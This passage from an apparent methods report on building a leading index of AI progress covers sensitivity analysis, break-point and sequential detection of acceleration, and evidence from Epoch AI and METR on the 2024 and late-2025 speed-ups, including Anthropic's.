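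*S*(*i*) = Var[E(*Y* | *X*(*i*))] / Var(*Y*)

It is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the builder settled this choice alone.

The total index is

*S*ᵀ(*i*) = E[Var(*Y* | all choices except *X*(*i*))] / Var(*Y*)

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the builder settled every choice except this one. It includes the choice's interactions, meaning effects that depend on the other choices.

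Both numbers can be calculated exactly because the worked index is small. The ratio versions for 2026 involve three choices: whether to fill in the automation series, which mean to use, and which weights to use. Together, these choices give the eight results already calculated, which range from 0.95 to 2.86 and have a variance of 0.443.

The four results without the automation series average 1.051, and the four with it average 2.125. The variance of these two averages is [(2.125 − 1.051)/2]² = 0.289, so the first-order index for filling in the series is 0.289/0.443 = 0.65.

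For the total index, the builder fixes the mean and the weights and compares the results with and without the series. With an arithmetic mean and equal weights, the results are 2.86 and 1.15, which have a variance of 0.729. The other three pairs have variances of 0.483, 0.121 and 0.064. The average of the four variances is 0.349, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.443 gives a total index of 0.79.

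| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out or fill in the automation series | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights or ECI doubled | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The builder can start with the choice that has a high first-order index. Here, better data on automation before 2026 would help far more than debating the weights. If a choice's total index is close to zero, the builder can fix that choice at any reasonable setting with little effect on the result. A large gap between the two indices suggests that the choice's effect depends on other choices. For example, the choice of mean changes the result by only 0.09 on average when the automation series is left out, but by 1.04 when it is filled in, because the ratio of 8 dominates an arithmetic mean.

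First-order indices add up to one only if the choices don't interact. They add up to 0.86 here and to 0.50 in the handbook's example, where half of the variance came from combinations of choices. In that example, the selection of experts had a first-order index of 0.07 but a total index of 0.40, so a builder who had changed one choice at a time would have thought the selection hardly mattered.

The results depend on which alternatives the builder includes. In a further analysis, the OECD fixed the aggregation method and found that filling in missing data had a total sensitivity index of only 0.005. The same step dominates the AI example because one whole series lacks a base period. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, since otherwise the variance doesn't divide neatly among them.

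With more choices, or with continuous data errors, the builder has to estimate the indices from random draws. The handbook's method needs *n* × (*k* + 2) calculations for *k* uncertain items, with *n* between a hundred and a few thousand. With six items and *n* at 1,000, that is 8,000 calculations, which is very little work for a computer when the index is this simple.

### Dropping one indicator at a time

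A simpler test is to remove each indicator in turn and rescale the remaining weights. For the version with an arithmetic mean and equal weights, without the automation series, the results are

| Indicator removed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Frontier ECI | 1 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Largest training run | 1 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Developers' revenue | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

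Without revenue, progress slows in both years. The same happens in the other five versions, because the compute series is constant and the calendar-year ECI gains fall. The apparent speed-up in 2026 therefore comes entirely from revenue. Revenue is a mostly lagging series, and shifts in market share distort it. Its 2026 value is also based on only a few months of data.

The OECD suggests simplifying an index by leaving out indicators that make little difference. When it dropped telephones and electricity from its eight-indicator example, 18 of the 23 countries kept the same rank and the others moved by at most two places. This advice is riskier for a leading index. Compute has no effect on the order of the years here because the series contains no yearly information, but real yearly figures might give the earliest warning of any indicator. The builder should remove an indicator only if it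 duplicates another or has no plausible link to the target.

### What to publish

Saisana and colleagues regard robustness as a property of a conclusion drawn from an index, not of the index itself, so the same index may firmly support one claim and give no support to another. They also point out that an index that covers one dimension is usually more robust than one that covers several, but not necessarily better. A builder could make the AI index very stable by filling it with near-copies of the ECI, but it would then miss everything the ECI misses.

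A suitable rule for publication is to report the range of results alongside the main figure and withhold any claim that reverses under a defensible choice. The builder has to list the defensible choices before calculating the index. Otherwise the builder can dismiss as unreasonable any alternative that changes a result they like, and a critic can keep inventing alternatives until one reverses it. A choice belongs on the list if someone who had not seen the results could give a good reason for it.

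Random data errors need a slightly different rule, because a few extreme draws will reverse almost any claim. The builder could require a claim to hold in at least 95% of the draws for each combination of choices on the list.

By this rule, the builder could not publish any of the three comparisons between years. The claim that 2026 was faster than 2025 holds in all six versions, but reverses if the years end on 15 December or if the builder drops revenue. The builder could publish the 2026 range of 0.95 to 1.15 for the four ratio versions without the automation series, as long as a note explained that other defensible choices widen the range in both directions. The builder could also report that the frontier ECI rose in each of the three years and that developers' combined revenue grew faster each year, because neither depends on the weights.

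## Detecting an acceleration in AI progress

Comparing one calendar year with the next is a poor way to find an acceleration, because the result can depend on the date that separates the two years. The usual alternative is to estimate the date of the change from the data.

### Two straight lines

The standard method fits two straight lines that meet at a break. If *y*(*t*) is a capability score at time *t* and *τ* is the date of the break, the formula is

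*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *d* after it. For each possible date, a computer finds the lines with the smallest total squared error, and then it keeps the date with the smallest error of all. The result is a ratio of slopes:

*R* = (*b* + *d*) / *b*

The builder reports an acceleration if *R* passes a threshold chosen in advance, such as 2.

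A search across many dates will usually find one where the slope seems to change, even if the series is steady apart from random errors. The ordinary test for such a change assumes the date was known beforehand. After a search of the middle 70% of the record, the test statistic must be more than twice as large to give the same confidence.

The method is also unreliable soon after a break, because there are few scores to fit the later line to. Suppose a developer releases a model every month and each score has a random error of one point. A separate line fitted to the first four scores after the break, which cover three months, has a typical error of 5.4 points a year in its slope. After a year, with 13 scores, the error falls to 0.9 points a year.

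The measured acceleration can depend heavily on where the trend line is split. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted two lines to its own scores. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the ratio to 4.28, because the later line then covered only about two months.

### False alarms in simulated data

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested the method on simulated data, so they knew whether an acceleration had happened. They made the capability of the simulated models grow faster from a set date, while benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They then generated benchmark scores, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models.

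With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

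In simulations of steady progress, however, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise level and the length of the record.

This makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose the chance that progress has really accelerated is 10% before anyone looks at the data, and that the method detects 90% of true accelerations. The probability of a true acceleration after an alarm is

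(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.090 / 0.432 = 21%

An alarm has a 42% chance of being right at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations and a 16% chance at the highest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 10% for that chance to reach 50%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 2%.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a builder checked four times a year and the errors were independent, a 38% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 85% of years without an acceleration. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind call their method fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for finding possible accelerations to investigate. They suggest that sequential tests or other time-series methods might do better.

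### Sequential tests and regime-switching models

A sequential test is designed for data that arrive over time, so it takes account of the repeated checks. One common version, the cumulative sum, adds up the amounts by which progress exceeds a reference pace. Suppose the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) normally gains 1.2 points a month and the builder wants to detect a doubling to 2.4. The reference pace is halfway between them, at 1.8. If *g*(*t*) is the gain in month *t*, the running total is

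*S*(*t*) = max[0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *g*(*t*) − 1.8]

The builder signals an acceleration when *S* exceeds a threshold, such as 1.5. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detection. The builder can use simulations to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

If the pace doubles permanently, *S* rises to 0.6, 1.2 and then 1.8, crossing the limit in the third month. A single gain of 4 points raises *S* to 2.2 immediately, but it then falls to 1.6 and 1.0 as progress returns to its old pace. Requiring *S* to stay above the limit for three months would screen out the single gain and still detect the doubling in the fifth month.

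A regime-switching model instead assumes that progress is always in one of two hidden states, slow or fast. Economists use such models to identify recessions. In the simplest version,

*g*(*t*) = *μ*(state) + *e*(*t*)

where *μ* is the average gain in each state and *e* is random error. The model also includes the probability of moving from one state to the other. Each new observation changes the estimated probability that progress is in the fast state.

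Suppose the two paces are again 1.2 and 2.4 points a month, the random error has a standard deviation of one point, and the fast state starts with a probability of 10%. If the index gains 2.6 points in each of the next four months, and we ignore the chance of a switch during those months, the probability of the fast state rises to 22%, 43%, 66% and then 84%. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because readers can decide how sure they need to be before acting.

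Both methods need more data than the AI record can supply. The frontier doesn't advance every month. In Epoch AI's September data, for example, no model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5. A regime-switching model also has to estimate how often the pace changes, and one or two changes are too few for that. For now, a builder could run a cumulative sum with a limit set by simulation, and use the two-line method to estimate the date and size of any change it detects.

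### The acceleration of 2024

Three analyses by Epoch AI, one of them with Google DeepMind, found that the frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024.

| Analysis | Placing of the break | Earlier slope, per year | Later slope, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Stone* paper, 2025 | Estimated as April 2024 | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
| Analysis of ECI scores to December 2025 | Estimated as April 2024 | About 8 points | About 15 points | 1.9 |
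| Analysis of ECI scores to August 2026 | Set by type of model | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |

These results are not independent evidence, because they use much the same scores. The *Rosetta Stone* result also fell just short of that paper's threshold of 2, so its detector would not have reported the acceleration. METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks, also began growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that acceleration at 40% and dates it to October 2024.

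The estimated break in the ECI seems a little early, since it comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's latest analysis suggests an explanation. It fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, without requiring the lines to meet. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in February 2024. A method that forces the lines to join can't represent a jump, so it may have compensated by placing the break too early.

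People were slower to recognise the change than the simulations would suggest. In August 2025, about a year after the break, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He thought progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, meaning that the number of doublings per year had slightly more than doubled. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

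Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, made a broader test. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability.

| Curve | Formula for the score at time *t* | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Split by model type | One line for reasoning models, one for others | Can jump and change slope |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | Changes once at most |
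| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, more sharply for a larger *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, since a burst of releases can look like faster progress.

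Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the measures well, so it was unclear from the data whether the pace had changed once or was still rising.

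The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have sped up much less in other kinds of work.

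### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for a later acceleration comes mainly from one company. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
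|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval rules out steady progress, but it covers only random error under one set of analytical choices. Another reasonable set lowers the estimated acceleration to 10%. This lower end of the range matters most because a slight distortion of the scale could produce an acceleration that small even if progress were steady.

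METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An index of the whole frontier should use 1.4, since 1.9 describes only one developer.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the contributions are additive, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. Using the estimate of 1.4 instead gives a factor of about 1.3. METR thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration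 over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the question.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic could have benefited from looking fast to investors, but also from looking safe to regulators, so the direction of its incentives is unclear.

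### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

One alternative explanation is that Anthropic made a single jump when it trained a much larger model, Mythos. When Mythos first appeared, Todd considered whether its high scores were a fluke, the result of Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. If compute was the cause, the pace would later return to normal, because a company can't keep making increases of that size.

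The unreleased models weaken the case for a jump alone. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is still plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart this way and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from using it. dprkay also infers from the dates that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests.

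METR's statement about training compute doesn't completely rule out the jump. It could mean that compute did not start growing faster, which would still allow an unusually large one-time increase.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong page that now includes a reply to METR, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, and the frontier's doubled with it, while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's pace then doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up later because it scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

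Epoch AI's September scores fit this account for Anthropic. They show a clear break in late 2025 and no sign of one in 2024. Anthropic's best score rose by 12 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 13.5 a year between that version and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 22 a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI's scores are less clear. Its best score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 16.5 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which looks like a steady pace. If the later period starts instead with GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the later rate is 21 points a year, and OpenAI also seems to have sped up in late 2025.

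The frontier as a whole may also be starting to rise faster than its trend. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicted that a new record in mid-November would score about 168, with a 90% range from 165 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. One model at the top of the range is weak evidence, especially as Epoch AI had changed its method in the meantime, but a few more such scores would be hard to reconcile with a single break in the trend in 2024.

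OpenAI's internal data have led to a similar dispute. In late November, METR reported that the company's pretraining loss had begun to improve faster. gw (2026) replies in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. A backlog like this would make progress look fast until the company used it up.

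Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that other OpenAI data count against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and code output per person also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a company with nearly as good a model should also be seeing a large gain. However, the number of experiments is a doubtful measure of that gain, because compute may limit it and researchers with better tools might choose better experiments without running more.

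### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things, so later data should favour some of them over others.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| A jump from a larger model | Anthropic returns to its old pace | Scores and training compute of several more models the size of Mythos |
| A late scale-up of reinforcement learning | The pace stays high, then slows as this training stops growing so fast | Each company's quarterly compute for reinforcement learning |
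| A backlog of earlier research | Rapid gains end when the backlog runs out | The dates when researchers found each method and when the company first used it |
| Faster research because of AI | The pace keeps rising as AI improves, at every company with similar tools | Algorithmic progress with compute and staff numbers held fixed |

Only future models' scores can show whether progress jumped once and then returned to its earlier pace. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic is gaining about 29 ECI points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. After six months, its best model would score about 7 points higher at the faster pace than at the earlier one. The 90% range for a leading model's ECI is about 3 points either way, so two or three new models should be enough to tell which pace Anthropic is following.

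Separating AI's contribution from that of reinforcement learning is harder, because both could raise scores for several years. Hiring complicates this further, and two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it as one of the most important causes. The best evidence would be a figure for how much each company's methods improved with compute and staff held constant, divided between pretraining and later training because better reinforcement learning cannot explain a gain in pretraining efficiency. Estimates of this kind for Anthropic are among the redacted evidence.

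### A rule for giving a signal

The two-line method tests for an acceleration that already shows in capability scores. A leading index should signal one earlier, using data on compute and research. Like the Conference Board's recession rule, the index's rule can require a change to be large, lasting and widespread.

Let CI(*t*) be the average z-score of the components' growth rates in quarter *t*, and let *D*(*t*) be the diffusion index, which is above 50 when more components are speeding up than slowing down. The index gives a signal if all of these conditions hold:

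- Size: CI(*t*) is at least 1.5.
- Duration: CI(*t* − 1), the value for the previous quarter, was also at least 1.5.
- Breadth: *D*(*t*) is above 50, and the compute and research families both have an average score above zero.

The limit of 1.5 is a judgement, because there are too few past accelerations to calibrate it. Suppose the index has four equally weighted components whose growth rates are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Chance alone would then lift the average above 1.5 in about 3% of quarters. The base period is so short that the estimated standard deviations could be a third too low, which would raise that share to about 10%.

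The duration condition is meant to reject one-off jumps, which raise the growth rate for a single quarter. It also makes a signal more credible. At the lowest false-alarm rate from the simulations, 14%, a second independent alarm would raise the probability of a true acceleration from 42% to 82%. At the average rate of 38%, it would raise the probability only from 21% to 38%. In practice, alarms in neighbouring quarters are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. The condition also delays the signal by another three months. To give earlier notice, the builder could publish a provisional warning when the index meets the other two conditions for one quarter.

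The breadth test needs a condition for each family because the diffusion index can pass even when the change is concentrated in one family. Suppose chip sales score +4 and capital spending +3, while the automation rating scores −0.5 and the productivity survey −0.1. The average is 1.6, which passes the size test. If both compute series are speeding up, the automation rating is slowing down and the survey shows no clear change, the diffusion index is 62.5, which also passes. But the research family averages −0.3, so there is no signal, because an investment boom alone should not count as faster research.

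Breadth also matters when judging whether a signal was right. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data on AI's work inside two companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the tasks differ, a constant gap would not be evidence about the pace of progress. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the inferred one should have. A capability score could therefore confirm an acceleration that has hardly affected real research. The index's builder should report the pace on real work beside the official verdict.

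The rule also needs a time limit, or a builder could defend any signal by saying that the acceleration is still to come. Two years would be reasonable. A signal would then count as a false alarm if the target's dating rule placed no research speed-up within two years of it. Because a speed-up can be dated only after a full year of faster progress, it could take three years to judge a signal.

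## Testing whether any indicator moved before the accelerations

A signal rule is worth following only if its signals tend to come before accelerations. The accelerations of 2024 and late 2025 allow only a trial test of this, because neither came close to the fourfold speed-up proposed as the target, and the second is clear only at Anthropic.

### How to test a claimed lead

The tester first fixes the dates of the accelerations and the rule for a signal, so that neither can change after the results are known. The builder must not have used these dates to choose the indicators or set the threshold. The tester then goes through the record month by month, using only the figures available at the time. A signal is a hit if an acceleration follows within a stated period, and a false alarm if none does. An acceleration without a signal is a miss. The lead time of a hit is counted from the day the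 signal became public, not from the month the data describe.

Even dating the accelerations is difficult. Epoch AI dates the first acceleration to April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. An indicator that turned in July 2024 would be three months late by the first date and three months early by the second.

The stated period also affects how easily a signal counts as a hit. With events in April 2024 and October 2025 and a limit of two years, a signal in any month from April 2022 to September 2025 would be a hit, so false alarms would be impossible. With a limit of six months, only 12 of those 42 months qualify, and a signal in a random month would be a hit 29% of the time. A two-year limit is too long for this record, though it is reasonable for a rare event.

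If the index gives probabilities, the tester can use the quadratic probability score. Let *p*(*t*) be the forecast probability of an acceleration in period *t*, and let *r*(*t*) be 1 if one happened and 0 if not. Over *n* periods,

QPS = (1/*n*) × Σ 2 × [*p*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)]²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose an index gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 70% and 40% for four periods, and an acceleration happens only in the third. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, and the score is twice their average, or 0.15. Someone who said 25% every time would score 0.375. The comparison with a constant forecast is necessary because low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If an acceleration happens in one period out of twenty, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.10 despite never predicting an acceleration.

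The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve tests an index without fixing a threshold. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of pre-acceleration periods that give a signal against the share of ordinary periods that do. Suppose the index stood at 1.8 and 0.9 in two quarters before accelerations, and at 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 in four ordinary quarters. A threshold of 1.5 gives a signal in one of the two pre-acceleration quarters and no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.8 gives a signal in both, plus a false alarm in one of the four ordinary quarters.

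The area under the curve is the chance that a random pre-acceleration quarter has a higher value than a random ordinary one. The pre-acceleration quarter has the higher value in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the area is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, with so few quarters, random numbers would give an area at least this large 13% of the time.

### What moved before each acceleration

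Code output at Anthropic is the best candidate for a leading indicator. According to Anthropic, the amount of code each person merged was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026. The first rise probably began several months before October 2025, which METR's assessment gives as the start of the faster period. A causal link is also plausible, because faster coding could speed up research. But Anthropic's chart includes the second quarter of 2026, so outsiders saw it long after the acceleration and got no advance warning from it.

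Revenue probably sped up before October 2025 as well. The frontier developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If it had kept to the 2024 pace through September 2025, it would have had to grow at an annualized rate of about fifteen-fold in the last quarter to reach 4.7-fold for the year. That is nearly twice the rate Todd reports for early 2026.

Market share makes this lead less impressive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic. If OpenAI had grown 3.5-fold and Anthropic ten-fold in 2025, roughly their usual rates, their combined revenue would have grown 4.4-fold without either company's growth speeding up.

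Chip rents did not rise before either acceleration. They fell by about 30% a year until their first sharp rise, which began around the start of 2026. Chip sales were a better indicator of the 2024 acceleration, since they grew about six-fold in 2023, but their growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year and did not signal the second acceleration.

Training compute is hard to judge because outsiders know little about recent models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos, found no reliable compute estimates for these models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Some of these advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4 in 2025. An index that tracked the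 largest known training run would have missed them. The statement doesn't cover every Claude model, so Mythos could be an exception.

Compute for experiments may matter more than compute for any single training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers proportionally more compute as they become more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes research 1.46 times faster, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If the argument is right, research compute rises in response to AI's help, so it would move with the acceleration or slightly after it.

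The table uses April 2024 and October 2025 as the event dates.

| Indicator | Before April 2024? | Before October 2025? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Perhaps: six-fold growth in 2023 | No: slower growth since 2024 | No growth rate for 2022 to compare |
| Training compute | No visible change | No visible change | Few figures for recent models |
| Research compute | No data | Perhaps moved with it | Inferred from a model, not measured |
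| Chip rental prices | No: still falling | No: rose afterwards | One source |
| Developers' revenue | No data on earlier growth | Probably, through market share | Yearly figures |
| Adoption by firms and programmers | Too little earlier data | Unclear for firms; coding agents spread with it or afterwards | Different surveys and measures |
| AI's share of research work | No data | No data | Series begins in 2026 |
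| Code output per person at Anthropic | No: flat until 2025 | Probably, by several months | Not public at the time |

None of the eight series clearly led both accelerations. The entry on coding agents relies on Anthropic's finding that the share of GitHub projects using them has more than doubled since late 2025. Code output was flat in 2024, but this is not necessarily a failure of that indicator, since Anthropic's own pace does not seem to have changed that year.

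Capability scores did not signal the 2024 acceleration in advance either. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind projected frontier scores from the trend at the start of September 2024, and the projection was slightly below the actual scores over the following year. They deliberately chose the date least favourable to the projection, just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model.

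The shortfall was small partly because the trend already included some months of faster progress. Based on the slopes estimated later, a forecaster who extrapolated the pace before April would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year, roughly a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The back-test also appears to use capability scores from a fit that included 2025 data, which a forecaster in 2024 would not have had.

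Choosing a better curve would not have solved the problem. In Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves, the best predictor used a separate line for reasoning models, and nobody could have fitted that line before developers had released several such models.

### Why two accelerations prove little

As with recessions, a useless indicator can have a perfect record by luck. If it has a 50% chance of moving before each acceleration, it has a one-quarter chance of leading both, so about five out of twenty useless candidates would pass the test. The chance that none would pass is 0.3%. Trying several versions of each candidate makes a lucky pass more likely. A builder who tests revenue in total, by company and per customer has three chances to find a lead. If the three versions were independent and useless, at least one would lead both accelerations 58% of the time.

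A mixture of good and bad candidates is more realistic. Suppose four of the twenty are useful and each lead an acceleration 80% of the time. On average, 4 × 0.8² ≈ 2.6 useful candidates and 16 × 0.25 = 4 useless ones would lead both accelerations. An indicator that led both would then have only a 39% chance of being useful.

With twenty useless candidates, the tester would need nine accelerations to bring the chance that any of them has a perfect record to below 5%. The two accelerations on record are 18 months apart, so at that rate the other seven would take more than ten years.

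### Finding more events

Treating each company separately gives more events to test. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss may add another change around March 2026. These different dates are useful for testing indicators based on a company's own data. If code output is a leading indicator, each company's output should have turned before that company's own acceleration. National adoption and chip rents can't be tested this way, because the figures are the same for every company.

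The companies' accelerations may have a common cause. If both came from scaling up reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, an indicator that moved before both would have predicted only one development. If gw is right that OpenAI's 2026 change came partly from a backlog of old research, that change would be a poor test of whether an index can predict faster research.

Looking at skills separately gives more cases, including one with no acceleration, the machine-learning problems of WeirdML. Such a case is valuable because any signal of an acceleration would be a false alarm. The accelerations in the ECI, time horizons and mathematics are much less valuable as separate hits, because they all followed the arrival of reasoning models, and the ECI and the mathematics index share some mathematics tests.

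If *n* events have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they hold about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent events. With six events and a correlation of 0.6, that is 1.5, which is fewer than two unrelated accelerations would provide.

Older fields of AI have longer records. In image recognition, the best error rate in the ImageNet contest dropped from about 26% in 2011 to about 15% in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won. In chess, the program Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 after its developers added a neural network. A builder could check whether research papers or computing power had changed pace before such advances. However, both examples look more like jumps than lasting changes of pace, and both came from the spread of neural networks. Neither field had an equivalent of AI's share of research work or of frontier developers'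 revenue, so a builder can't use these cases to test the most promising components of the index.

### Forecasters as a rival to the index

The main alternative to an index is to ask people what they expect. Forecasters can consider every series in the index and anything else they think is relevant. An index that predicts no better than they do has little value as a warning, though it might still be cheaper or easier to check.

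The forecasters who had thought most about rapid acceleration did not foresee the latest one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They had just added two predictors, AI developers' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, because they saw serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons alone.

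METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of a pace that fast in November had been less than 4% even under the most aggressive of their August models, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. If the event did happen, a 4% forecast gets a quadratic score of 1.84, close to the worst possible. Adding two indicators that an index would also use had not prevented such a low forecast.

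One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, especially on a question that attracts attention because its answer was surprising. The 4% also came from a model, not from Kokotajlo's overall judgement, and the factor of 1.7 depends on METR's uncertain guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

The same group had made the opposite error before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure it later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group judged AI's effect on the pace of research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

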